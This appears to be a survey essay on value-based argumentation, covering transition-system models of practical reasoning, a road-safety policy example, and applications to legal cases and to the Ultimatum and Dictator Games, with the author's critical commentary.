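- A transition function, $\tau(q, j)$, which gives the state that results when the agents perform joint action $j$ in state $q$.
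- A set of values, $V$, and a function that marks each step between states as promoting, demoting or not affecting each value:

$$\delta : Q \times Q \times V \rightarrow \{+, -, =\}$$

Joint actions matter because an agent controls only its own part of what happens. The traveller can catch his train and still miss his friend, so his action appears in one joint action where the friend waits and another where the friend leaves. If an outcome depends on chance, the model can include an extra agent called Nature, whose action determines that outcome.

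The map also shows how two agents can frame a problem differently. In an abstract example from the 2007 paper, one agent recognises three relevant propositions and the other only two. The second agent therefore cannot distinguish some of the first agent's states. It also leaves out some of the first agent's actions and values.

Once the agents have agreed on a map, an agent can read off its arguments. In state $q_0$, agent $i$ has an argument for action $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is its part of some joint action $j$ with

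$$\tau(q_0, j) = q \quad \text{and} \quad \delta(q_0, q, v) = +$$

for a value $v$ that it holds, provided that the new state also realises some goal. A minus sign gives an argument against the action in the same way. Most of the attacks follow from the critical questions:

1. An argument against an action attacks the arguments for it.
2. Arguments for different actions attack each other if the agent can only do one of them.
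3. A doubt about the facts, or about what others will do, attacks the arguments that depend on them. Its value is truth.

The result is a value-based argumentation framework in which each argument has a single value because it comes from a single mark. An action that promotes four values therefore has four arguments for it, and each has to survive on its own. The defendant in *Young v Hitchens* faced the same difficulty in the 2003 framework.

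The marks have a technical flaw. The function $\delta$ depends only on the first and last states, so it cannot mark joint actions differently when they share both. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) contains an example. Trevor and Katie have to get from Liverpool to Paris for a conference. Flying is quicker, and the train is more comfortable. Each can choose either, so there are four joint actions, all of which begin with both people in Liverpool and end with both in Paris. The diagram correctly marks each joint action with different values, but $\delta$ has to give all four the same marks.

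In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon corrected this by adding a second function that marks the joint actions themselves. In their example, Tom enjoys fishing but his friend Dick does not. They end up with the same fish whoever goes, but only Tom's trip promotes pleasure.

Both functions still return only signs, so a policy that saves one life gets the same sign as a policy that saves a thousand. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mentioned in a footnote that the functions could return numbers instead, but did not pursue this.

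### Speed cameras

The researchers' fullest public policy example is a model of the British debate about road deaths, which is the source of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's education-or-cameras example. *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* (2011), by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, contains the original version, which draws on responses to a government consultation from road safety organisations, motoring lobbies, civil liberties groups and others. Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through the final version in their survey chapter.

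Three propositions describe each state: road deaths are too high, many motorists break the speed limit, and the government respects privacy. All three are true at present. The government can install cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Motorists may or may not slow down, and Nature determines whether deaths fall. The values are life, the government's budget, freedom (which here means privacy) and compliance with the speed limit.

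| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Keep speeding | Stay high | Nothing | Nothing |
| Installs cameras | Keep speeding | Stay high | Budget | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Stay high | Compliance | Freedom |
| Educates drivers | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
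| Educates drivers | Keep speeding | Fall | Life | Budget |

The second row presumably reflects the income from fines. The last row relies on the generous assumption that education makes drivers skilled enough to cope with excessive speed.

The table gives the government three arguments for cameras: they would save lives, make drivers comply with the limit and help the budget. It gives two for education, which would also save lives and improve compliance. The objection to cameras is that they demote freedom, and the objection to education is that it demotes the budget. The table also includes three doubts about the facts. Motorists may not slow down, which would undermine both compliance arguments and the claim that cameras save lives. Slower driving may not reduce deaths, which would also undermine that claim. Motorists may instead slow down, in which case cameras would not help the budget.

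The facts come first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that motorists will slow down and that slower driving will save lives. The budget argument for cameras then fails, because its value cannot protect it against truth. Six arguments remain:

| | Cameras | Education |
|---|---|---|
| For | Life; compliance | Life; compliance |
| Against | Freedom | Budget |

Each objection attacks the two arguments above it, and the arguments for cameras and for education attack each other. Nothing attacks the objections, so every audience accepts both. An audience can therefore accept an argument for cameras only if it ranks that argument's value above freedom, and an argument for education only if it ranks that argument's value above budget.

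The government might rank budget first, then life, then freedom, then compliance. With this ranking, the budget objection defeats both arguments for education. The freedom objection defeats the compliance argument for cameras but not the life argument, because life outranks freedom. The government therefore installs cameras to save lives, while still accepting that the loss of privacy is a real drawback.

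If freedom moves above life, the order is budget, freedom, life, compliance. The freedom objection, that cameras intrude on privacy, now defeats both arguments for cameras. Education is still too expensive, so the government does nothing.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also say that a government with the order freedom, budget, life, compliance would educate drivers, but this does not follow from their own defeat rule. Budget still outranks life and compliance, so the budget objection still defeats both arguments for education. Freedom also outranks life and compliance, so the freedom objection rules out cameras, and the government does nothing. For the government to choose education, life must rank above budget, in the order freedom, life, budget, compliance. The budget objection to saving lives then fails, while the freedom objection still rules out cameras.

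With compliance in last place, the possible results are as follows.

| Order of the other three values | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom | Cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life | No action |
| Freedom, budget, life | No action |
| Freedom, life, budget | Education |
| Life first, followed by the others in either order | Tie between cameras and education |

If compliance can rank above budget, education can also win through the compliance argument. A government that ranks freedom first, then compliance, budget and life, would fund education to make motorists obey the law, but not to save their lives. The cost objection therefore rules out education only when budget outranks both life and compliance.

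Atkinson and Bench-Capon put budget first because they treat it as a hard constraint, which is a questionable use of a ranking. Whether the government has the money is a matter of fact, and the critical questions already include one about whether an action is possible. Ranking budget above life instead means that saving any number of lives would not justify any expense.

The difference becomes clear if motorists keep speeding. Cameras then save no lives but help the budget. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that a government with the value order budget, life, freedom, compliance would still install them for the money. So would a government with the order budget, freedom, life, compliance, because it ranks budget above freedom and so can reject the freedom objection. That government would not give up privacy to save lives but would do so for revenue. A government that respected privacy but could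 not afford driver education would not have to give up privacy for revenue.

### What counts as promoting a value

The agents read their arguments from the map, but someone still has to mark the plus and minus signs on it. People disagree about these signs as well as about rankings. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, give the example of fairness, which some people think requires equal outcomes and others equal opportunities, so two politicians who both rank fairness first may put opposite signs on the same tax.

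Thomas van der Weide, a researcher at Utrecht University, started his work from this problem. In 2009 he, Dignum and colleagues objected that existing approaches assume a function that determines which values an action promotes. Values are abstract and people can interpret them in many ways, so what promotes them is open to debate. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (2010), by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, agents may share a value but disagree about what constitutes it.

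Van der Weide and Dignum defined a value as a preference over states. Fairness, for a given agent, is an ordering of states from less fair to more fair. The notation $s <_v s'$ means that state $s'$ is better than state $s$ with respect to value $v$. An action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ promotes $v$ if $s <_v s'$ and demotes it if $s' <_v s$. They also added argument schemes for reasoning about these preferences, so two agents can argue about what fairness means before they argue about how much it matters.

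An order over states also enforces a consistency that the 2007 definition lacks. The function $\delta$ can put any sign on any step, so a careless designer could mark both a tax rise and its repeal as promoting equality. A government could then promote equality forever by alternating between the two. An order over states rules this out, because if a step in one direction is an improvement, the reverse step is a setback. However, marking actions works better for values that concern the act itself rather than its result. For example, an order over states can't represent Tom's pleasure in fishing unless the state also records who did the fishing.

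Later measures of alignment also rely on preferences over states, but they add up how much better or worse the states become. Van der Weide's orders do not need such amounts, so an agent can decide that one tax system is fairer than another without saying by how much.

Verheij made a related criticism of the 2003 framework, that it assigns values to arguments statically. His example is the Dutch debate about letting homeowners deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income. One might expect a liberal party to object that the deduction distorts the housing market and inflates prices, but the VVD, a liberal party, fiercely opposed abolishing it. Verheij suggests that a key reason was that the deduction reduced the tax burden on people with high incomes. The deduction demotes one liberal value and promotes another, and the framework could not represent the second value or an argument about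 either effect.

Verheij proposed translating the framework into DefLog, a logic in which one claim can support or attack another, and these links are themselves claims that people can dispute. "The deduction promotes low taxes for high earners" becomes a link between the policy and the value. An economist who thinks the benefit goes to other people can attack the link without attacking the policy or the value.

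He also represents the VVD's ranking as an attack on a link. The party prefers low taxes to a free housing market, and he has this preference attack the claim that the deduction demotes a free market. This seems to be a mistake if we read the link as a claim about the policy's effect, because preferring low taxes doesn't make the housing market any freer. A preference should be able to outweigh an objection without making it false.

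Atkinson and Bench-Capon revised their scheme in *States, goals and values*, published as a journal article in 2016 after an earlier version in 2014. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the revision addressed two weaknesses. Much of the questionable information was built into the map, so nobody could dispute it once the reasoning had begun, and goals could be little more than sets of states.

The revised scheme replaces these built-in judgements with three sets of if-then rules. One set derives goals from the basic facts of a state. Another determines which values those goals promote or demote. The third set contains causal rules, which work out the next state from the current one and everybody's actions. An agent can now justify a plus sign by pointing to the rules behind it, and an opponent can challenge a particular rule. Because a rule about fairness applies to every step on the map,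 a designer who wants to interpret fairness one way for taxes and another way for schools has to make the distinction explicit.

The rules for goals allow four kinds of purpose:

- to *achieve* something good that is not yet the case, such as general obedience to the speed limit;
- to *remedy* something bad that already exists, such as a high number of road deaths;
- to *maintain* something good that would otherwise end, such as privacy under threat from a planned surveillance scheme;
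- to *avoid* something bad that would otherwise happen, such as an overspent budget.

The 2007 scheme had trouble with the last two because it required a proposition to change. A government that successfully protects privacy changes nothing, so its success shows only when compared with what would have happened otherwise.

### Thinking more than one move ahead

The 2007 scheme also considered only the next state. This was enough for Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example puzzle, in which a farmer has to take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. His boat holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds.

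The farmer ranks his possessions first, then progress across the river, then his dog's company. He chooses the best-supported action at each step, so he rows the chicken over, returns alone, takes the dog, brings the chicken back, takes the seeds, returns alone and fetches the chicken. The puzzle's two standard solutions differ in whether he takes the dog or the seeds on his second trip across, and he takes the dog because he values its company.

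Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that the farmer does not need to look ahead, but that is because they looked ahead for him when they defined progress. The key step in the puzzle is bringing the chicken back. Their definition treats carrying something back as a smaller setback than returning to an earlier state, because a backward step might lead to a solution.

*Taking the Long View* gives a chess problem on which this method fails. A player can force a draw immediately by repeating moves. A safe alternative keeps the draw available and offers an easy win if the opponent makes a mistake. A third, adventurous move leads to a complicated position that either side could win. Repeating moves saves time, and the adventurous move is exciting. If the player looks only at the next state, he has no reason to make the safe move, because it takes time and gains him nothing. If he looks one step further,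 he sees that it may bring the satisfaction of winning without any risk of losing.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore added reasons about the future. An action may make a good result possible on the next move, guarantee it, risk losing it or rule it out. They point out that these reasons differ in strength even when they concern the same value, because a risk is less serious than a certainty. Ranking the values cannot express this difference, which they left for future work. In the chess problem, the choice also depends on the player's confidence of beating the opponent in a complicated position, and the scheme doesn't record that confidence.

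The same paper splits the scheme into linked steps. An agent must show that the circumstances hold, that the action is possible and that it would promote the value, with separate arguments for each step. An opponent can attack one of these premises or argue that the agent should do something else. Whether the second kind of attack succeeds depends on how the audience ranks the values.

There is also an attack that no ranking can resist. If respect for the moral law is one value among others, an agent can ignore it by preferring money. To prevent this, a designer can use an *undercutter*, an argument that the reasoning does not apply in this case. If lying is wrong, then the fact that a lie would be profitable gives the agent no reason to lie, however it ranks profit. The agent can proceed only if some further argument defeats the moral objection. This gives a moral rule much the same protection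 that truth has against wishful thinking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon were unsure whether it was ever desirable, and it does put a great deal of trust in whoever decides which rules get the protection. (Bench-Capon and Modgil later examined the opposite case, in which an agent's values justify breaking a norm.)

### Ethical theories for agents

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2020), Bench-Capon returned to how an agent should treat moral considerations, and considered agents based on three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it follows the right rules, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the paper as contributing a new computational account of virtue ethics that uses value-based reasoning.

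Value-based reasoning suits virtue ethics better than it suits consequentialism or deontology, because a ranking of values already roughly describes a person's character. For example, someone who regularly puts other people's safety before his own comfort is considerate. A consequentialist usually wants to know how much good an action would do, and plus and minus signs do not record amounts. A deontologist needs rules that preferences cannot override, which is why the scheme had to add undercutters.

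A theory of virtue also has to hold that some characters are better than others. The 2003 framework avoided such judgements by letting each audience bring its own ranking of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the 2020 paper used the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs as a basis for identifying values. The hierarchy runs from food and safety at the bottom to self-fulfilment at the top. A designer could use it to justify having an agent secure one person's food before another's self-fulfilment, which is more guidance than the earlier framework offered. However, Maslow was describing what motivates people, and the order in which people pursue their needs does not by itself show how a good agent should rank them.

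## Ranked values applied to court cases since 2005

Court cases have recorded verdicts, so they test a model of ranked values more strictly than a policy debate with several reasonable outcomes. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (2005), represented the wild animal cases in a value-based framework. They included the disputes over the fox, the ducks and the fish, and added one over a harpooned whale that someone else found on a beach, one over an escaped parrot called Chester, and two over stray burros in New Mexico.

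The model has twenty-four arguments, labelled A to Z without P and R. (In their later chapter Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the number as twenty-six, but their table also lists twenty-four.) All but four have one of five values: clear law, useful activity, property rights, economic activity, and the principle that courts should not make law, called judicial restraint below. To apply the model to a case, one removes the arguments that do not fit its facts. The plaintiff wins if argument A survives. These are the arguments that decide *Pierson* and *Young*:

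| | Argument | Attacks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pursuer has a right to the animal | | None |
| B | The pursuer did not have possession | A, T | Clear law |
| E | The pursuer had made an effort that promised success | B | Clear law |
| M | Mere pursuit is not enough | E, O | Clear law |
| O | A reasonable prospect of capture is enough | M | Useful activity |
| S | The defendant was competing with the plaintiff | E | Economic activity |
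| T | The competition was unfair | S | Economic activity |
| U | Courts should not regulate competition | T | Judicial restraint |

### The fox

In *Pierson*, argument M comes from Judge Tompkins's majority opinion and argument O from Judge Livingston's dissent. The two arguments attack each other, so Dung's framework has two preferred extensions, only one of which contains A. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so he loses his claim to the fox if there is a tie. The framework therefore gives the right verdict but does not explain why the judges disagreed.

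The outcome depends on whether encouraging people to kill foxes is worth some uncertainty about who owns them. If clear law outranks useful activity, M defeats O. M also defeats E, because they share a value. That leaves B undefeated, so B defeats A and the hunter loses, as he did in 1805. If useful activity ranks higher, O defeats M, which leaves E to defeat B, and the hunter wins.

Bench-Capon and colleagues reconstruct *Pierson* a second way, using the argument scheme for actions and four imaginary participants: a lover of the sport, an opponent who thinks it cruel, and the two judges. Livingston again ranks the public benefit of hunting above the benefit of less litigation. Tompkins, who ranked public benefit lower in the first version, now denies that the court should consider it at all. Both versions give the same result for the fox, but they would differ in a case where protecting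 the hunter did not make the law less clear. Tompkins could then rule for the hunter because of the public benefit in the first version, but not in the second.

### The fish

*Young* is harder. Both men were fishing for a living and the plaintiff's net had nearly closed, so the analysis uses different arguments. These form a cycle in which B attacks T, T attacks S, S attacks E, and E attacks B.

If clear law outranks economic activity, S's attack on E fails, so E defeats B and the plaintiff wins. If economic activity outranks clear law, B's attack on T fails, T defeats S, and E again defeats B. The plaintiff wins either way, so the defendant could not have won by persuading the court to rank these two values differently. He needed another argument, and the court accepted U, the argument that the legislature, not the judges, should decide what counts as unfair competition. If judicial restraint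 outranks economic activity, U defeats T. S then survives and defeats E, B defeats A, and the defendant keeps the fish.

S promotes economic activity and E promotes clear law, so S defeats E only if clear law does not outrank economic activity, a condition the published accounts leave out. Of the six complete rankings of the three values, only the one that puts judicial restraint first, economic activity second and clear law third gives the defendant the fish. A judge who puts clear law first has to rule for the plaintiff, which is odd because clear law was the purpose that favoured the defendant in Berman and Hafner's reading of the case.

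The cause seems to be the value assigned to E. A rule that rewards "effort promising success" is the sort of vague rule that Tompkins objected to, yet it is labelled as promoting clear law. If E were labelled as promoting useful activity instead, a judge who ranked clear law first would reject its attack on B, and the defendant would win. The verdict therefore depends as much on this label as on the ranking.

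### Different times and places

Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude from *Young* that a court that ranked economic activity above judicial restraint would reject U's attack on T, and the plaintiff would win on the same facts and arguments. They think a future court might overturn the decision, because attitudes to regulating competition shift back and forth. Courts in different places may also differ, as attitudes to the death penalty did between Georgia and Minnesota in the 1970s. They quote Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in *Furman v Georgia* (1972) that stare decisis, the rule that courts follow precedent, "would bow to changing values".

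The framework can explain a reversal as a change in how courts rank values, so that both decisions made sense when the judges made them. This is an advantage over a program that only compares facts with precedents, which has to treat a reversal as an error by one of the courts. But someone can propose a changed ranking whenever a court decides two similar cases differently, so the proposal means little without other evidence of the change, such as new legislation or a run of decisions in the same direction.

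Verdicts can also change without any change in the ranking. In the whaling case, *Ghen v Rich* (1881), the industry had a custom that a whale belonged to whoever had harpooned it. The custom gives the plaintiff an argument that attacks U. This argument promotes judicial restraint, because a court that upholds an established custom is not inventing a rule. U promotes the same value, so the attack defeats U for every audience.

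Ranking judicial restraint against economic activity is also strange. If restraint is one value among others, a judge can rank it below economic activity and regulate competition, but restraint was supposed to settle whether judges may do that. Tompkins's refusal to consider public benefit at all, in the second reconstruction of *Pierson*, is perhaps a better model of how a judge defers to a legislature.

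The animal cases later helped to decide *Popov v Hayashi*, a dispute over who owned the ball from a record-breaking Barry Bonds home run. Popov got his glove to the ball, but Hayashi came out of the scramble with it. The parties cited the hunting precedents, and researchers added the dispute to their model. The judge ordered the two men to sell the ball and split the money, an outcome that is hard to represent in a framework where the plaintiff's claim either succeeds or fails.

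### CATE and the trade secret cases

Seven animal cases are too few to show whether a ranking of values predicts outcomes. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) used American disputes over stolen trade secrets for a larger test in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*. Their program, CATE (Case Theory Editor), lets a user build a theory of the kind Bench-Capon and Sartor described. It warns the user about inconsistent preferences and turns the theory into code that decides cases.

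The cases came from research on CATO, which had described them with 26 factors. CATO had no values, so Chorley and Bench-Capon, who say plainly that they are not legal experts, assigned each factor to one of five:

- making confidentiality agreements;
- taking reasonable efforts to protect one's own secrets;
- developing products by legitimate means;
- avoiding questionable means, such as bribery or deception;
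- the material worth of the secret.

They used 14 cases to build and refine the theories and kept 18 for testing. One method of building a theory stayed close to the facts of a few precedents, another used as few factors as possible, and another started from a ranking of the values and looked for cases to support it. That ranking put confidentiality agreements first, then legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, with the other two values tied for last.

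When the highest-ranked rule that applied decided each case, the refined theories got between three and eight of the 18 test cases wrong. This is a weak result because plaintiffs won 14 of the 18, so always choosing the plaintiff would have given four wrong answers. Only four of the 24 combinations of theory and method did better.

A more specific test of values added the factors that a theory had not used, placing each one according to its value alone. For the theory built from a ranking, this reduced the errors on the test cases from five or six to three or four, which suggests that a factor's value is related to how much it matters. For the theory that stayed close to precedent, the results on the test cases were mixed.

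Chorley and Bench-Capon then replaced the ranking with numbers. The lowest values got a weight of 0.1, and each higher value got double the weight below it plus 0.1, giving 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. The program added up the weights on each side and chose the side with the larger total. Errors fell to between one and five, this time out of all 32 cases. Always choosing the plaintiff would have got 11 wrong. The 32 include the 14 cases used to build the theories, so this isn't a pure test of prediction, but the result is clearly better than the earlier ones.

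The researchers then gave factors different shares of a value's weight. For instance, publishing a secret counted more heavily against its owner than telling a few outsiders. The best version made one mistake in 32 cases. However, the researchers could adjust each factor's position on its scale to get the best result, and a close fit is not surprising with so many adjustable positions and so few cases.

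### AGATHA's search for a theory

CATE relied on people to build the theories, a task that Chorley and Bench-Capon (2006) automated in *AGATHA*. AGATHA takes a case and a set of precedents, and plays both sides of the argument with moves based on HYPO's. Each move produces a new theory, which AGATHA keeps only if it decides the case for the side that made the move. For *Young*, AGATHA produced ten theories, including the four that Bench-Capon and Sartor had worked out by hand. Several of the ten were duplicates.

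The trade secret experiments started from a dispute over a cocktail recipe. Tony Mason, a restaurant owner, invented a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade and told only his bartenders how to make it. He gave part of the recipe to a sales representative of the Jack Daniel's distillery in return, he said, for a promise that his band would appear in a promotion. The distillery used the recipe in a national campaign without involving him.

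Even eight precedents gave rise to 2,855 theories, so AGATHA needed a way to judge which were worth developing. A companion program called ETHEL (Evaluation of Theories in Law) gave each theory a score, the sum of three numbers:

1. *Simplicity.* A theory with one preference between rules starts at 100, and each further preference takes off 10 per cent. ETHEL then subtracts the percentage of preferences that are arbitrary, and two fifths of the percentage that rest only on a preference between values.
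2. *Explanatory power.* This is the percentage of cases that the theory decides correctly, with half credit for those it cannot decide.
3. *Explanatory power once complete.* This is the same percentage after ETHEL adds the unused factors and places them by their values.

A theory with two preferences, one of them arbitrary, therefore scores 90 − 50 = 40 for simplicity. If that preference rests on values instead, the theory scores 90 − 20 = 70. An appeal to values loses fewer points than a bare assertion, but it still loses some because no precedent directly supports it. ETHEL also raised the scores of theories that came later in the argument and theories that left the opponent with no reply.

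AGATHA either generated every theory or used a version of A*, a standard search method, to develop only the most promising ones. The table shows how many of 33 cases the best theory explained.

| Precedents | Theories, full search | Cases explained | Theories, A* | Cases explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| 6 | 653 | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| 8 | 2,855 | 31 | 36 | 29 |

For comparison, Chorley and Bench-Capon cite a test of ten methods on 187 trade secret cases. IBP, a program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley, was right 91.4 per cent of the time, and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, 86.5 per cent. No other method exceeded 77.8 per cent. Explaining 30 of the 33 cases would roughly match IBP's rate.

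The comparison is biased in AGATHA's favor because the table reports the best theory out of dozens or thousands, measured on the same 33 cases that ETHEL used to score them. People had also picked the precedents. When AGATHA could draw on all the cases but cited only those closest to the dispute, its best theories explained between 24 and 27 cases. Still, the experiments show that a program can find a compact set of rules and value preferences that fits most of the decisions, and can produce the argument that led to that set.

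### Learned weights in VJAP

In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013), Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues moved from building whole theories to using argument schemes in which each factor has a value and a side it favours. Matthias Grabmair's VJAP also builds arguments from schemes and values, but it learns numerical weights from past cases.

*Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (2017) describes VJAP, a system that starts with the values behind trade secret law and a record of how different facts affect them. For each case, VJAP builds a graph of arguments that balance the good and bad effects on these values and compare the balance with the trade-offs in precedents. Weights determine how much confidence passes from each argument to the next, and the final confidence gives the predicted verdict. VJAP repeatedly adjusts the weights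 to fit past decisions. It also writes a legal argument for its prediction.

VJAP weights the effects of facts on values, whereas the 2003 framework ranked the values themselves. A fact that greatly helps a lesser value can therefore outweigh one that slightly harms an important value. VJAP also does not need a single ranking for every dispute, because it can search for a precedent in which a court made a similar trade-off.

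Learned weights are much harder to dispute than an explicit ranking of values. A lawyer can dispute the claim that productivity matters more than avoiding lawsuits, and knows what sort of evidence would count against it, whereas a learned weight is there because it helped to reproduce past verdicts. Learned weights may also be rationalisations, as inferred rankings may be, because a good fit doesn't show that the judges weighed anything in that way.

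### Do courts rank values or balance them?

The weights that replaced CATE's rankings differ less from a ranking than they seem to, so they are weaker evidence that courts balance values by degree. Each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined; for example, 1.5 is more than 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1. If each value counts once per side, the larger sum therefore goes to the side with the highest-ranked value that the other side lacks, as it would under a ranking. Several weak reasons can outweigh a strong one only if the program counts every factor separately.

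Chorley and Bench-Capon tried both ways of adding up and found almost no difference. Applying the weights above to two of their cases, both won by the defendant, suggests why the question is hard to settle with such a small sample.

| Case | Counting each value once | Counting every factor |
|---|---|---|
| *CMI* | Plaintiff 1.8, defendant 1.0 | Plaintiff 1.8, defendant 2.7 |
| *MBL* | Plaintiff 1.8, defendant 2.5 | Plaintiff 3.3, defendant 2.5 |

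In *CMI* the plaintiff had a confidentiality agreement and had taken security measures. The defendant had five weaker factors, including that competitors knew the information and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in public. Counting every factor is the only way to get the right verdict. In *MBL* the plaintiff had two factors relating to confidentiality agreements, and counting both gives the wrong verdict.

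Legal doctrine offers better evidence for balancing. Many constitutional courts apply a proportionality test to measures that limit a right. They consider whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would do as well, and whether the gain is worth the loss. The last step makes no sense if the more important value always takes priority. Giovanni Sartor, Bench-Capon's co-author in 2003, later worked on the logic of this test and argued that it requires judging how much is gained and lost, but not necessarily in numbers. A judge can strike down a law because it intrudes seriously on privacy for a slight gain in safety, without putting a figure on either or holding that privacy matters more than safety in general.

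A defender of rankings can reply that a person's ranking may change. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow people to change audience from one dispute to the next, or even during a dispute. Chorley and Bench-Capon likewise doubt that lawyers rank values in the abstract, as politicians might when they draft a law, and think lawyers would rather rank them in the light of the facts. On this view, the judge in the privacy case ranks privacy above safety in that case because the intrusion is serious and the gain is slight. This keeps the ranking but removes its main use in law, because if the order depends on the facts of each case, a ranking inferred from *Keeble* is of little use for *Young*. The ranking the judge adopts also still depends on the degrees of intrusion and gain.

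Some apparent ranking or balancing of values may instead be a test of whether the plaintiff has a claim at all. Chorley and Bench-Capon rank material worth last on the ground that the parties usually agree that the secret is worth something, but they concede that a lawsuit over a worthless secret would be pointless. Material worth is therefore more like a condition of having a claim than an unimportant value. Chorley and Bench-Capon's five values also correspond closely to the five issues that IBP took from the legal definition of a trade secret claim.

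*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) makes that structure explicit by dividing a decision into stages. The court works out which factors the facts support, uses those factors to resolve each issue, and then applies the law's definition to the resolved issues. Issues generally provide necessary and sufficient conditions for the outcome, so a plaintiff who fails on a necessary issue loses, however strong the rest of the case is. This would explain *CMI* without any arithmetic, because information that its owner has made public is no longer secret.

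It cannot be quite so simple, because the plaintiff in *Goldberg*, another test case, had also disclosed the information in public and won. The court must have found that the disclosure did not settle the issue of secrecy. Factors can still conflict within a single issue, so a judge who follows the stages in order may have to rank or balance values to resolve it.

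## Tests against economic games and human judgement, 2012 to 2023

Unlike most people's decisions, court verdicts leave some record of the values behind them, because judges write down their reasons. Bench-Capon's group turned to experimental economics to find out whether value orderings also describe how ordinary people decide, since the choices there are simple and many results already existed. Two researchers in Argentina later asked students directly what they valued and which arguments they accepted.

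### Dividing a sum of money

In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player may reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. If people cared only about their own money, dictators would give nothing, and first players in the Ultimatum Game would offer the smallest possible amount, which second players would accept. People rarely play like that. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016), cite an analysis of 37 papers on the Ultimatum Game in which the average offer was 40 per cent of the sum and players rejected 16 per cent of offers.

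In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (2008), Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already explained the dictator's choice by preferences among social values, without utilities or numerical weights. They also used the model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same choice, with the same payoffs, in different words. On this account, the wording affects the choice by affecting which arguments come to a player's mind.

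A 2012 model covered the Ultimatum Game as well. It used a value-labelled transition system in which each joint action consists of an offer and a response, and it had six values:

- the proposer's money;
- the respondent's money;
- generosity, which the proposer promotes by giving away a reasonable amount;
- equality, which an even split promotes;
- the proposer's contentment, which an accepted low offer promotes and a rejection demotes;
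- the respondent's contentment, which a good offer promotes and an accepted low offer demotes.

Accepting a low offer gives both players some money and pleases the proposer, but it demotes equality and the respondent's contentment. A respondent who ranks either of those above money has a reason to reject the offer and receive nothing.

The proposer's choice is harder to model because its result depends on how the respondent ranks the values, which the 2012 model had to make assumptions about. In 2016 Atkinson and Bench-Capon replaced these assumptions with a probability that the other player will cooperate or accept, and compared actions by expected utility.

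They illustrate the method with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A player can always secure 1 by defecting, so gains and losses count from there. Someone who values only her own money should defect whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that she values the other player's money half as much as her own, and that the other will cooperate with probability $p$. Then

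$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = 3.5p$$

and she does better to cooperate as long as $p$ is below two thirds. If defecting against a cooperator would also cost her 1 in guilt, her expected return from defecting falls to $2.5p$, and she should cooperate whatever $p$ is.

These results depend on the weights as well as the ranking. Someone who values the other player's money at a tenth of her own has the same ranking as someone who values it at half, but without guilt she always does better to defect. So the 2016 model is no longer a test of value orderings alone.

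### Fitting values to fifteen societies

Researchers from several social sciences had run these games in fifteen small-scale societies and found large differences. The Lamelara, who hunt whales from canoes with crews of a dozen or more, offered 58 per cent on average in the Ultimatum Game and rejected no offers. Among the Machiguenga, whose families are almost entirely self-sufficient, over three quarters of offers were below 30 per cent, and respondents rejected only one. The Hadza rejected 24 per cent of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some offers for being too low and others for being more than half. How much people cooperated in their work and how much they traded in markets helped to explain the differences.

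Atkinson and Bench-Capon turned these features into weights. They linked generosity with cooperative work, and they linked the respondent's contentment with trade, where people benefit from not angering the other party.

| Society | Weights | Best offer in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Generosity 1, own money 0.3 | Equal split |
| Used to trade | Respondent's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | Equal split |
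| Neither | Own money 1 | Low |

The offers roughly match those in the experiments, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon call these encouraging preliminary results. But they chose the weights after seeing the data, and nobody had measured what the Lamelara or the Machiguenga valued. With six adjustable weights and four sizes of offer, some set of weights was very likely to fit. Even refusing more than half the money is easy to explain afterwards by saying that the respondent put equality first.

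The offers are also weak evidence about values, because a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous if respondents reject low offers. The Hadza rejected 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less. At that rate, a proposer who offered 20 per cent would keep about 46 per cent of the money on average, while one who offered 40 per cent would keep 60 per cent if everybody accepted. Atkinson and Bench-Capon likewise advise against low offers because respondents are more likely to reject them, leaving the proposer with nothing. The Dictator Game avoids this problem because nobody can reject the dictator's offer.

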